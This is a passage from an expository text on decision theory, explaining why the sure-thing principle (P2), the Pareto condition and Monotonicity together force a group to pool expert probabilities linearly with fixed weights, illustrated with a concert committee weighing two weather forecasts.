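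This example also shows that a theorem Elkin and Pettigrew draw from Mongin's work is worded too broadly. They say that any pooling method other than linear pooling will, for some profile, rank one option above another although every expert prefers the second. They define linear pooling with a given set of weights, so the clinic's method doesn't count as linear pooling. Yet it never contradicts a preference that all the doctors share, because it always uses some weighted average of their probabilities. The theorem does hold for methods that, for at least one profile, produce a probability measure that isn't a weighted average of the experts' under any weights, as geometric pooling does.

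Hill distinguishes the question of what a group may believe given one set of expert opinions, or profile, from the question of what rule it should use for every possible profile. If the group maximizes expected utility, the Pareto condition is enough to show that its beliefs for a given profile must be some weighted average of the experts' opinions. Only a condition that connects different profiles can make the weights the same for all of them. Dietrich makes a similar point about a well-known derivation of linear pooling by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler. All its conditions apply within a single profile, so the weights could change arbitrarily from one profile to the next.

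### Both unanimity conditions without P2

The committee that values each act at the lower of its two forecasters' expected utilities satisfies both unanimity conditions, because the lower of two numbers can't go down if neither number does. This is true whether we compare the forecasters' values for two acts or their values for one act under two profiles.

To see how this rule violates P2, take an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow. Ellsberg used an urn like this in 1961 to study people who knew nothing about the split between black and yellow. Here the group has two experts instead. Expert 1 is certain that all the other balls are black, and expert 2 is certain that they are all yellow. Someone will draw one ball, and each bet pays 1 if the ball has a colour that the bet names:

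| Bet | Value to expert 1 | Value to expert 2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The group prefers the bet on red to the bet on black. It also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". But the first two bets both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and changing that common payoff to 1 turns them into "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Under P2, a group that prefers red to black must therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". (Whether it would be unreasonable for the group to choose as it does is a separate question.)

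No linear pool can produce this pattern. If expert 1 has weight w and expert 2 has weight 1 − w, the bet on black is worth 2w/3, so the group prefers red only if w is less than 1/2. "Red or yellow" is worth 1 − 2w/3, so the group prefers "black or yellow" only if w is more than 1/2. With equal weights, the group is indifferent in both choices.

Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, describe the lowest-value rule as the extreme case of a more general method. The group considers a set of possible weightings of the experts, and values each act at the lowest weighted average that any of them gives. If the set contains every possible weighting, the lowest average puts all the weight on the expert who values the act least.

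They find this extreme a little too cautious because it ignores how many experts hold each view. Suppose nine experts give an event a probability of 0.4 and one gives it 0.1. The group values a bet on the event at 0.1, as it would if nine experts had said 0.1 and only one 0.4. A smaller set of weights avoids this. If no expert may receive more than 0.2 of the total weight, the bet is worth 0.34 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

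A rule made less cautious in this way can still violate P2. In the urn problem, suppose the group considers every weight on expert 1 from 1/4 to 3/4. It then values the bet on black at 1/6 and the bet on "red or yellow" at 1/2, while the other two bets keep their values of 1/3 and 2/3. Its preferences are therefore the same as before. As the calculation for linear pools shows, the first preference requires a possible weight below 1/2 and the second requires one above 1/2, and this range includes both.

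Hill proved that the two unanimity conditions lead cautious groups to exactly this family of rules. He assumes at least three states and a group that always values acts at their lowest expected utility over some set of probability measures, and he allows the experts to be cautious in the same way. If such a group satisfies the Pareto condition and weak independence, it must use a set of weightings. Weak independence keeps this set the same for every profile, much as Monotonicity would fix the clinic's weights, but even together the conditions don't reduce the set to a single weighting.

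A rule can also violate P2 without being especially cautious. Yang considers a group of three experts that values each act at the median of their expected utilities. This rule satisfies both unanimity conditions, since a median can't fall if none of the three numbers falls. The group prefers mixing acts in some cases but not in others. Suppose the experts value one act at 0, 0 and 2, and another at 0, 2 and 0. The group values each act at 0 but an even mixture of them at 1, because the experts value the mixture at 0, 1 and 1. If the 2s were −2s, the group would value the mixture at −1 and prefer either act unmixed.

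The median rule can break P2. Suppose one expert is certain that the ball will be red, another that it will be black, and the third that it will be a third colour. A bet that pays 1 on red is worth 1, 0 and 0 to them. The median is 0, so the group is indifferent between the bet and nothing. Now suppose both options also pay 1 if the ball is black. The first option is now worth 1, 1 and 0 to the experts, with a median of 1, and the second is worth 0, 1 and 0, with a median of 0. The group now strictly prefers the first option, even though the only change was to a payoff that both options share.

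## Why the three conditions together force fixed weights

A group that satisfies P2, the Pareto condition and Monotonicity must use linear pooling with fixed weights, though any two of these conditions allow some alternative.

The first of the proof's three steps comes from Yang. The second and third are worked out here because Yang's theorem uses a fourth condition that is unnecessary for this proof.

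### Step 1: only the experts' valuations matter

Call the experts' expected utilities for an act, written in order, the act's *list*. On the forecasts for Saturday, the park has the list (109, 89.5) and the hall has the list (100, 100). The Pareto condition and Monotonicity together imply that the group's value for an act depends only on its list. That is, there is a single function I such that

U(f) = I(EU₁(f), EU₂(f), …, EUₙ(f))

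for every act f and every profile. Under the lowest-value rule, I is the lowest number on the list. The clinic with two doctors has no such function, because it valued the same bet differently under two profiles that gave it the same list.

Two cases are easy. If two acts have the same list under one profile, every expert finds each of them at least as good as the other, so by the Pareto condition the group values them equally. If one act has the same list under two profiles, the group values it equally under both, by Monotonicity. But neither condition directly compares one act under one profile with a different act under a different profile. Yang connects such cases by a chain of changes, each of which alters the act or the profile but never both. In this short chain, the list is (75, 25) in every row:

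| Rodrigo's probabilities (heavy, light, dry) | Stefan's probabilities (heavy, light, dry) | Act (heavy, light, dry) | Why the value is the same as in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3/4, 1/4, 0) | (1/4, 3/4, 0) | (100, 0, 0) | |
| (3/4, 1/4, 0) | (1/4, 3/4, 0) | (100, 0, 150) | Pareto |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 5/6, 1/6) | (100, 0, 150) | Monotonicity |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 5/6, 1/6) | (0, 0, 150) | Pareto |

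In the first row, neither forecaster thinks a dry day is possible, so the payoff on a dry day can change to 150 without affecting either valuation. In the third row, both forecasters have moved all their probability for heavy rain to other states while keeping their valuations the same, so the payoff for heavy rain can now change too.

The same method works for any two acts and profiles with the same list. We first move each expert's probability onto the best and worst states for the first act, without changing any expected utility. (Rodrigo did this when he decided that light rain was impossible and still valued the park at 109.) That leaves at least one spare state, to which everyone gives probability zero. We give that state the best or worst payoff of the second act, then move probability onto it from the state whose payoff it replaces. That state is now spare, and repeating this step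 a few times leads to the second act and its profile.

We will need two facts about I later. First, I(c, c, …, c) = c. If every expert values an act at c, they all find it as good as a sure payoff of c, so by the Pareto condition the group does too. Second, I never falls when numbers on the list rise. Take an act that pays a large amount in one state and a small amount in another. The experts can produce either the lower list or the higher one by dividing their probability differently between those two states, and Monotonicity then applies.

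Hill had already proved a version of Step 1 for the cautious groups in his theorem. His weak independence condition lets a group combine its experts' valuations one way for the park and another way for the hall. He showed that adding the Pareto condition removes this freedom. Yang's version holds however cautious the group is.

The chain includes some unrealistic forecasts, since real forecasters would hardly rule out dry weather one moment and heavy rain the next. The proof can use these forecasts because an aggregation rule must assign a preference to every profile. A group that wanted a rule only for the forecasts it was likely to receive would need a different proof.

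### Step 2: P2 and the ranking of lists

We want to turn P2, which concerns the payoffs of acts, into a condition on lists. This is easiest under a profile in which some state matters to only one expert. Suppose Rodrigo is certain of heavy rain, while Stefan gives light rain and a dry day probability 1/2 each. An act that pays (x, y, s) then has the list (x, (y + s)/2), so its payoff on a dry day affects only Stefan's valuation.

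Suppose also that the committee puts a value of 60 on any act that is worth 100 to Rodrigo and nothing to Stefan, so that I(100, 0) = 60. Consider four acts:

| Act | Heavy rain | Light rain | Dry | Value to Rodrigo | Value to Stefan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 120 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 100 |

The committee values A at 60 by assumption, and B at 60 because both forecasters do, so it is indifferent between them. A and B both pay nothing on a dry day. Raising that payoff to 80 turns them into C and D, and P2 requires the committee to be indifferent between those too. So I(100, 40) = I(60, 100).

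The same construction works for any two lists v = (v₁, v₂) and y = (y₁, y₂). Under this profile, the acts (v₁, 2v₂, 0) and (y₁, 2y₂, 0) have those lists. Raise the payoff on a dry day by 2t in both. Rodrigo's valuations stay the same and Stefan's rise by t, so the new lists are (v₁, v₂ + t) and (y₁, y₂ + t). By P2, the group ranks them as it ranked the original two. If the forecasters swap roles, the same argument covers a change in Rodrigo's valuations. Making one change after the other adds any list z = (z₁, z₂), so

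I(v) ≥ I(y) exactly when I(v + z) ≥ I(y + z).

The argument needs Step 1 because P2 applied only to the actual forecasts for Saturday would not give the result. Both forecasters give a dry day a probability of one half, so a higher payoff on a dry day raises both valuations equally, and no single payoff affects only one forecaster's valuation. Step 1 shows that the group ranks lists the same way under every profile of forecasts, so we can prove a fact about lists under a convenient profile and use it under all the others.

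The lowest-value rule fails here. It assigns 0 to both (100, 0) and (0, 0). If we add 50 to Stefan's valuation in each list, the rule assigns 50 to (100, 50) but 0 to (0, 50).

### Step 3: from a ranking to a weighted average

Let c be the group's value for the list v. The constant list (c, c) has the same value, since I(c, c) = c. By Step 2, adding z to both lists keeps their values equal:

I(v + z) = I((c, c) + z).

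The right-hand side can be worked out in the same way. The list z has the same value as the constant list with I(z) in both places. Adding (c, c) to both of these gives I(z + (c, c)) = I(z) + c. Since c is I(v), it follows that

I(v + z) = I(v) + I(z).

So I(v₁, v₂) is the sum of I(v₁, 0) and I(0, v₂). Doubling v₁ must double I(v₁, 0), and halving it must halve I(v₁, 0). The same holds for every other fraction. It holds for irrational multiples as well, because I never falls when a number on the list rises, and any irrational number lies between fractions as close to it as we like. Therefore I(v₁, 0) = w₁v₁, where w₁ = I(1, 0), and likewise I(0, v₂) = w₂v₂, where w₂ = I(0, 1). Neither weight is negative, because I(1, 0) and I(0, 1) are at least I(0, 0), which is 0. They sum to one because w₁ + w₂ = I(1, 1) = 1. For every act f,

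U(f) = w₁EU₁(f) + w₂EU₂(f).

This is the expected utility of f under the probability measure w₁P₁ + w₂P₂, which is the linear pool. The weights come from I, which is the same for every profile, so the weights are fixed.

For the committee, I(100, 0) = 60 gives Rodrigo a weight of 0.6. The lists (100, 0) and (60, 60) have the same value, so adding (−60, 40) to both produces two lists that also have the same value, (40, 40) and (0, 100). An act worth nothing to Rodrigo and 100 to Stefan is therefore worth 40 to the committee, which gives Stefan a weight of 0.4.

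The park's list, (109, 89.5), is the sum of (89.5, 89.5) and (19.5, 0). The first part is worth 89.5 and the second is worth 0.6 × 19.5 = 11.7, so the park is worth 101.2 and the committee should book it. The committee's one judgement about an imaginary case settled how to combine Saturday's two forecasts, so it never had to decide that directly. The same judgement settles every other choice the committee could face under any forecasts from these two people.

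### More than two experts

The simplest way to extend the argument to n experts uses n + 1 states. To change only expert j's valuation, we suppose that expert j divides their probability evenly between state j and the extra state, and that each of the others is certain of a state of their own. The rest of the argument is the same as before. If we choose the acts more carefully, three states are enough for any number of experts.

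Let v be any list, and let c = I(v). Suppose that expert j gives state 3 a probability of 1/2 and the other experts give it zero. Consider an act that pays M in state 1, −M in state 2 and c in state 3. If M is large enough, the experts can divide their remaining probability between states 1 and 2 so that the act has the list v. The group then values the act at c, the same as a sure payoff of c. Both options pay c in state 3, so if we raise that payoff by 2t in both, they must still be equally good by P2. This raises expert j's valuation of each option by t and leaves the other experts' valuations unchanged. Adding t to the j-th number therefore changes the group's valuation by the same amount whether the list is v or (c, c, …, c).

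The same argument works when every expert gives state 3 a probability of 1/2. In this case, all the valuations rise by t, and the sure payoff becomes an act that everyone values at c + t. So adding t to every number on any list raises the list's value by t.

Together, the two results show that if expert j's valuation rises by t, the group's value changes by I(0, …, t, …, 0), with t in the j-th place, whatever the other experts' valuations are. The group's value is therefore a sum of separate contributions, one from each expert, and the argument at the end of Step 3 turns these into fixed weights.

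### Yang's theorem and its fourth condition

Yang's Theorem 3.1 applies when there are at least three states, the aggregation rule satisfies the Pareto condition and Monotonicity, and the resulting group preference satisfies P2 for every profile. Under these assumptions, the rule is linear pooling with fixed weights if and only if it also satisfies *Weak Commutativity*.

Weak Commutativity concerns learning. Suppose two experts give three states the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and everyone then learns that state 1 has not occurred. If a group with equal weights pools first, it gets (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and conditioning on the news then gives (0, 0.4, 0.6). If the experts condition first, they get (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0.2, 0.8), and pooling these also gives (0, 0.4, 0.6). The order makes no difference because conditioning divides every remaining probability by 0.5 for both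 experts and for the group.

More generally, the condition applies if every expert gives an event E a positive probability and they all agree on the probability of each state outside E. The group must then rank acts given E exactly as it would if the experts had conditioned on E before the group pooled their opinions. If the two experts above had learned that state 3 had not occurred, Weak Commutativity would have required nothing, because they gave state 3 different probabilities. (Full Commutativity has no such restriction.)

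Yang offers two reasons for the restriction. First, experts who agree about every state outside E must have given E itself the same probability, so E's occurrence doesn't show that any of them is a better forecaster than the others. Second, a group that violates P2 may have no complete ranking of acts given an event, and then it is unclear what updating its preferences would mean.

The restriction avoids this problem for many such groups by making their set of probability measures *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if it contains every measure formed by combining the probability of E from one of its measures, the probabilities given E from a second, and the probabilities given not-E from a third. In the example, every average of the two experts gives state 1 a probability of 0.5, so the combined measure is the same as the second. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that rectangular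 sets are the ones for which a cautious group's plans agree with its later choices, if the group values acts at their lowest expected utility over the set and updates each measure separately.

*Consensus in Motion* (2025) arrives at a similar restriction in a framework where people assign probabilities to logical formulas. The members start out agreeing on some propositions, and new information may concern only those. Under linear pooling, agreement on the probability of E is enough to make the order of pooling and conditioning irrelevant, even if the experts disagree about the states outside E.

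### How Yang's proof works

Yang's proof also starts with the function I, but uses Weak Commutativity for the next step. Suppose again that I(100, 0) = 60, and consider an act that pays 100 in heavy rain, nothing in light rain and 20 on a dry day. Both forecasters give a dry day a probability of 1/2. Rodrigo puts the other half on heavy rain and Stefan puts it on light rain, so the list is (60, 10). Given rain, the list would be (100, 0), which is worth 60. Weak Commutativity lets the group replace the payoffs in the rain with a sure 60. The new act pays 60 in the rain and 20 on a dry day, and everyone values it at 40, so I(60, 10) = 40. In general, the value of a mixture of a list v and a constant list is the same mixture of I(v) and the constant.

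This does not yet imply fixed weights. *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences* (Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues, 2022) describes preferences with this property as the outcome of a game between two forces called Optimism and Pessimism. When the game is applied to experts, Optimism chooses a set of possible weightings, and Pessimism then chooses the weighting from that set that gives the act its lowest value. The median of three experts' valuations fits this description, because it equals the highest of the three values found by taking the lower valuation from each pair of experts. So the group always uses some weighted average of its experts' valuations, but the weights may depend on the act.

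P2 removes that dependence. Yang considers a profile in which every expert gives each of three states a positive probability. A theorem in *Supplement to "Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences"* (2022) then allows the group's value for an act to be calculated in two stages. The first combines the payoffs in states 1 and 2, and the second combines the result with the payoff in state 3. Each stage must be a weighted average of two numbers, and its weights can change only when the larger number becomes the smaller.

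To rule out even this change, Yang finds a number c such that the act (1, 1, 0) is exactly as good as (1, c, c). Both acts pay 1 in state 1. By P2, changing that common payoff to c leaves them equally good, so (c, 1, 0) is worth the same as a sure c. State 1 pays more than state 2 in (1, c, c) but less than state 2 in (c, 1, 0), so both equations can hold only if the first-stage weights are the same whichever of the two states pays more. The same argument with the states relabelled covers the second stage. The group therefore maximizes expected utility under every such profile, and Yang shows that this is possible only if I is a weighted average with fixed weights.

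The three-step derivation doesn't use Weak Commutativity. P2 already implies that adding a sure amount to every valuation adds the same amount to the group's value, and the rest follows from additivity in Step 3. So for a group that satisfies P2, Weak Commutativity follows from the other conditions, and someone who accepts those conditions can't avoid linear pooling by objecting to it. Weak Commutativity is not redundant in Yang's other theorems, which don't assume P2.

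### Why two states are too few

If the committee distinguishes only rain from dry weather, other rules satisfy all three conditions. Hill gives one that values each act halfway between the experts' lowest and highest valuations. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With only two states, the lowest and highest valuations of any act come from the forecasters with the most extreme probabilities. The group therefore chooses as if the chance of rain were 0.5, halfway between 0.1 and 0.9. It maximizes expected utility, so P2 holds. The unanimity conditions also hold, because the halfway point can't fall if none of the valuations falls.

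The weights are not fixed, however. If the second forecaster moves from 0.2 to 0.8, the group stays at 0.5, so a fixed weight for that forecaster would have to be zero. Any of the three could have been in that position, but their weights can't all be zero because weights in an average must sum to one.

With a third state, the same rule violates P2. Let each of the three experts be certain of a different state. A bet that pays 1 in state 1 is worth 1/2 to the group, so the group prefers it to nothing. If both options also pay 1 in state 2, each is worth 1/2, and the group is indifferent. With only two states, P2 rules out almost nothing, because two acts that agree in one state can differ only in the other, and the one with the better payoff there is at least as good by dominance.

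Hill's rule has a function I, so it satisfies Step 1, and the argument fails at Step 2. Step 1 can also fail, as geometric pooling shows. When there are two states and no forecaster reports a probability of 0 or 1, the geometric pool always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, and it rises when they rise. It therefore satisfies the Pareto condition and Monotonicity, as well as P2. Yet the value it gives an act depends on more than the list of the forecasters' expected values. Suppose that two forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.5 and 0.2, and that a bet pays 100 if it rains. With equal weights, the pool is 1/3, so the bet is worth about 33.3. If their forecasts are 0.25 and 0.1 and the bet pays 200, the pool is about 0.161 and the bet is worth about 32.3. The forecasters' expected values are (50, 20) in both cases. The chain in Step 1 needs a spare state to connect the two cases,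 and there isn't one here.

### Unbounded utility

Yang assumes that utility is unbounded, so every number is the utility of some payoff. The function I is therefore defined for every possible list. The assumption also guarantees that the payoffs 2v₂ and 2t in Step 2 exist, however large they are, and so do the payoffs M and −M in the argument for n experts. A concert's takings and losses are limited, so it matters whether the conclusion depends on the assumption.

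The argument still works if utility is bounded, although the derivation is longer. Suppose that all utilities lie between −1,000 and 1,000. In the argument for n experts, set M to 1,000 and let expert j give state 3 a small probability instead of 1/2. The same reasoning then covers small changes in expert j's valuation, for lists that are not too close to the limits. It extends to large changes because these are sums of small ones, each of which has the same effect wherever it starts, and continuity extends it to lists at the limits. Hill's main theorem, which concerns cautious groups, also holds with bounded utility, since multiplying all of an act's utilities by some fraction multiplies its value by the same fraction. When Hill extends the theorem to a wider class of cautious preferences, he does assume unbounded utility, and he leaves open whether the result holds without it.

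### What determines the weights

The three conditions do not determine the weights. Linear pooling satisfies them with any fixed weights, including a weight of one on Rodrigo and zero on Stefan, which would make the committee follow Rodrigo's forecast alone. With n experts, the group still has to choose n − 1 weights, because the weights sum to one. Yang calls them "credibility" weights, and Hill likewise reads them as the decision maker's confidence in each expert. But the conditions do not require the weights to reflect credibility, so equal weights chosen out of fairness would also satisfy them.

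The weights are also fixed only within one decision problem, because an aggregation rule applies to a given set of states. The committee could therefore trust Rodrigo more about the weather and Stefan more about ticket sales if it treated these as separate problems with separate rules. But the takings from an outdoor concert depend on both. Once the committee describes each state by both its weather and its ticket sales, it must give Rodrigo the same weight on both subjects to satisfy the three conditions.

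## Other derivations of linear pooling, and what happens when utilities differ

Economists and statisticians derived linear pooling from other assumptions decades before Yang. Some assumed that the group maximizes expected utility and respects its experts' agreement, while others made assumptions only about probabilities.

### One profile and a separating line

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about people who agree on all the probabilities but want different things. If each of them maximizes expected utility, and so does the group, and the group respects their unanimous preferences, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. The concert committee's forecasters instead share a utility function and disagree about probabilities, but a similar theorem holds. If the committee satisfies all of Savage's axioms, it maximizes expected utility under some probability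 measure P. If it also satisfies the Pareto condition for the forecasts it actually has, P must be a weighted average of those forecasts.

The proof is easiest to see in a picture. With three states, we can draw every probability measure as a point in a triangle, and the weighted averages of Rodrigo's and Stefan's forecasts form the line segment between their two points. Suppose P lies off this segment. Then we can draw a straight line that has P on one side and the whole segment on the other. Such a line has an equation of the form

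a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃ = c.

Let f be the act that pays a₁ in heavy rain, a₂ in light rain and a₃ on a dry day. The left-hand side is the expected utility of f, so f is worth more than c on one side of the line and less than c on the other. Both forecasters therefore prefer the same option between f and a sure payoff of c, and the committee prefers the other, which violates the Pareto condition.

If the committee's probabilities were (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), for example, it would refuse to pay 0.45 for a bet that pays 1 on a dry day, though both forecasters value it at 0.5. If they were (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), it would pay 0.35 for a bet on heavy rain that neither forecaster values at more than 1/3. With more experts or states, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The argument also works if utility is bounded, because we can shrink the payoffs and c by the same factor without changing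 any comparisons.

This argument applies to one profile at a time, so it doesn't rule out weights that change between profiles, as they did in the clinic with two doctors. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, addresses the same gap in a setting where people may also have different utilities. Brandl uses a condition about what happens when someone who was indifferent between all acts forms a preference. With some background assumptions, this condition makes each person's weights depend only on that person's own preferences. To make the weights constant, Brandl needs a further condition, that the group's ranking depends only on its members' expected utilities. This resembles Step 1 of the proof from P2.

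### What P2 contributes to this argument

P2 is one of the axioms that give the group a probability measure. A group that uses the lowest-value rule has no such measure, so there is no point P to separate from the segment.

But P2 and the Pareto condition don't guarantee a probability measure for a single profile. Suppose Rodrigo is certain of heavy rain, while Stefan thinks light rain and a dry day equally likely. The committee ranks acts by the score r³ + s, where r is the act's value to Rodrigo and s is its value to Stefan. The score is a sum of separate contributions from the three states, so P2 holds. It also rises whenever r or s rises, so the Pareto condition holds. If the prize is 1/2, a bet on heavy rain scores 1/8 and a bet against it scores 1/2. If the prize is 2, the bets score 8 and 2. The committee therefore bets against heavy rain for the small prize and on it for the large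 one, so we can't tell from its choices which it thinks more likely.

Savage's P4 rules out this dependence on the prize. The proof from P2, the Pareto condition and Monotonicity doesn't need P4, because Monotonicity connects different profiles. A committee that ranked acts by r³ + s under every profile would violate P2 once Rodrigo divided his probability between two states.

### If the group can only bet

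The separating argument also assumes that the act f exists. Savage's axioms allow a problem with only two payoffs, where every act is a bet on some event, and with three states, preferences among such bets don't determine the probabilities. Suppose both forecasters assign the states probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the committee assigns (0.55, 0.3, 0.15). All three rank every pair of events the same way, so the committee never contradicts its forecasters about a bet, though its probabilities aren't an average of theirs.

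Savage's P6 excludes this case by making events finely divisible. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that linear formulas are then the only solutions. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a shorter proof that begins with events that every expert considers an even chance:

1. If every expert gives E probability 1/2, they are all indifferent between betting on E and betting against it. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives E probability 1/2.
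2. Suppose each expert considers A and B equally likely, but the group gives A a lower probability than B. A theorem of Lyapunov's, which applies because events are finely divisible, provides an event whose probability for each expert, and for the group, is halfway between those of A and not-B. Every expert gives this event probability 1/2, but the group gives it less, which contradicts the first step. So the group's probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for it.
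3. Lyapunov's theorem also provides events at every other point between two given ones, and the same kind of averaging shows that the dependence is linear.

This proof uses only the experts' indifference, so some weights might be negative. With weights of 2 on Rodrigo and −1 on Stefan, the committee's probabilities would be (0, 1/2, 1/2). It would be indifferent whenever both forecasters were, but it would pay nothing for a bet on heavy rain that they value at 1/6 and 1/3. The full Pareto condition rules this out. According to *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022), Mongin's condition on how the group compares the likelihoods of events is necessary and sufficient for linear pooling. The paper also derives almost linear rules from a relaxed version of that condition.

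### Pooling one event at a time

Statisticians usually start by assuming that the group has a probability measure, and ask how it should depend on the experts' measures. One common answer is an independence condition, which says that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. They also require the group to give an event probability zero if every expert does. If there are more than four events, which means at least three states, these two conditions imply linear pooling with fixed weights. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, credit this classic result to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981).

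The proof needs only a few changes of forecast. In this table, each pair gives Rodrigo's probability and then Stefan's:

| | Heavy rain | Light rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday's forecasts | (1/6, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/6) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Changed forecasts | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The pair of forecasts for a dry day is the same in both rows, so the committee's probability for a dry day must be the same in both. The total probability it gives to the two kinds of rain is therefore also the same. In the second row, heavy rain gets all of that total, because both forecasters rule out light rain.

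The committee's probability for a state depends only on the state's pair. If the forecasters moved the pair (1/2, 1/2) from heavy rain to light rain, the pair for a dry day would stay the same, so the committee would give light rain the probability it had given heavy rain. We can therefore write D(x) for the probability the committee gives any state with the pair x, and the table shows that D(1/6, 1/3) + D(1/3, 1/6) = D(1/2, 1/2). The same reasoning gives D(x) + D(y) = D(x + y) for any two pairs that can belong to different states. Since D is never negative, the argument at the end of Step 3 shows that it is a weighted average. Rodrigo's weight is D(1, 0) and Stefan's is D(0, 1).

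The derivation needs both conditions. The committee that averaged its forecasts with an almanac satisfies independence but gives rain a positive probability when both forecasters rule it out. Geometric pooling preserves zeros but violates independence, because the rescaling depends on the forecasts for every state.

### How this condition differs from P2

P2 is not a premise of this theorem, which does not involve acts. A group could pool its experts' probabilities linearly and then use the pooled probabilities to make the choices in the Allais paradox that violate P2.

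The two conditions still look alike, since both prevent something outside an event from affecting the group's attitude to it. Under P2, if two acts have the same payoffs outside the event, their ranking must not depend on what those payoffs are, given fixed expert opinions. Under independence, the group's probability for the event must not depend on how likely the experts think the other possibilities are relative to one another. Neither condition implies the other. The clinic always satisfies P2 but violates independence, because its probability for the first infection depends on what the second doctor suspects instead. The lowest-value rule violates P2, but the value it gives a bet on an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

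Independence is much closer to Monotonicity. A bet on an event keeps its value to every expert exactly when every expert's probability for that event stays the same. So if a group maximizes expected utility under every profile, Monotonicity implies independence, and the Pareto condition implies that the group preserves zeros. Linear pooling with fixed weights then follows from the statisticians' theorem. This proof is shorter than the three-step proof, but it assumes expected utility, which the three-step proof derives from P2.

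Dietrich and List defend independence partly on democratic grounds, because it makes the group's view on an issue depend only on its members' views on that issue. Independence also makes pooling simpler and prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the group's probability for one event by adding or removing others. But they find it implausible for artificial events like "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase". To judge the probability of that event, a group would surely want to know how likely its members think a blizzard is.

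They therefore study groups that assign probabilities only to certain events and their negations. Linear pooling still follows for many of these agendas if the group satisfies a stronger version of the condition about unanimous certainty. An exception is an agenda whose events form a chain, such as "less than 5 mm of rain" and "less than 10 mm". The group could then average the experts' probabilities for each event and square the result. Averages of 0.4 and 0.6 would become 0.16 and 0.36, which are still coherent.

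Another objection is that linear pooling can create a correlation that no expert believes in. Suppose two experts agree that rain and poor ticket sales are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.2, and the other gives each 0.8, so their probabilities for both happening are 0.04 and 0.64. With equal weights, the group gives each event 0.5 and both together 0.34, but if it considered them independent it would give both together 0.25. Dietrich and List note that a group cannot preserve such agreements while basing its probability for each event only on the experts' probabilities for that event, unless one expert dictates the group's probabilities.

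### When the experts also want different things

All these derivations of linear pooling assume that the experts share a utility function, or at least compare only bets for the same prize. Now suppose that Rodrigo and Stefan, who still disagree about the weather, own the concert together. Rodrigo cares only about the takings, and Stefan only about the size of the audience.

If the partnership satisfies the Pareto condition and maximizes expected utility, its value for an act must be a weighted sum of the partners' expected utilities, apart from a constant. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, derives this from a version of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose both weights are 1. The partnership can have extra takings worth 15 to Rodrigo or an extra audience worth 10 to Stefan, and the table shows what each would contribute to its total in each state:

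| | Heavy rain | Light rain | Dry | In every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra takings | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Extra audience | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 | 10 |

The partnership prefers the extra takings to the extra audience if it gets the same payoff in all weather. But it would rather have the extra audience if it rains heavily, because Stefan thinks heavy rain twice as likely as Rodrigo does. It therefore values "audience in heavy rain, takings otherwise" at 15.83, and takings in every state at only 15. This violates statewise dominance, and also P3, since the ranking of the two payoffs changes with the weather, so the partnership isn't maximizing expected utility.

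Different positive weights would not help, because the relative importance of takings and audience in each state would still depend on the ratio of the partners' probabilities for that state. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the ratio can be the same in every state only if the partners have identical probabilities. The only other option is to give one partner a weight of zero.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) found an early version of this conflict in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. If the pooling of beliefs respects unanimity and the whole procedure satisfies the Pareto condition, one member must dictate the group's beliefs. Mongin's theorems don't assume this separation, and they apply to a single profile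 of beliefs and values. They imply that if two people differ in both probabilities and utilities, a group that maximizes expected utility and satisfies the Pareto condition must adopt the preferences of one of them. With more people, there are exceptions when some of their probabilities or utilities are combinations of the others'.

A stronger Pareto condition rules out even dictatorship. It also requires the group to strictly prefer f to g whenever at least one person does and nobody prefers g. If Rodrigo is the dictator, the partnership violates this condition when he is indifferent between f and g but Stefan strictly prefers f, because the partnership is then indifferent too.

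### Why weakening P2 does not help

Mongin calls the sure-thing principle (P2) a "natural candidate to play the culprit's part", but keeps it. P2 did not cause the problem in the partnership. The weighted sum adds up a separate contribution from each state, so it satisfies P2 even though it violates P3 and dominance.

Mongin instead lets utility depend on the state. The weighted sum then satisfies every version of the Pareto condition, but the group no longer has definite beliefs. If, in heavy rain, audience counts for twice as much as takings, we can't tell from the partnership's choices how much of this comes from its probabilities and how much from its utilities. Mongin also considers a system that determines a person's probabilities from what they would prefer if they held certain other probabilities. The conflict then returns for any set of states in which the members' tastes differ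 enough.

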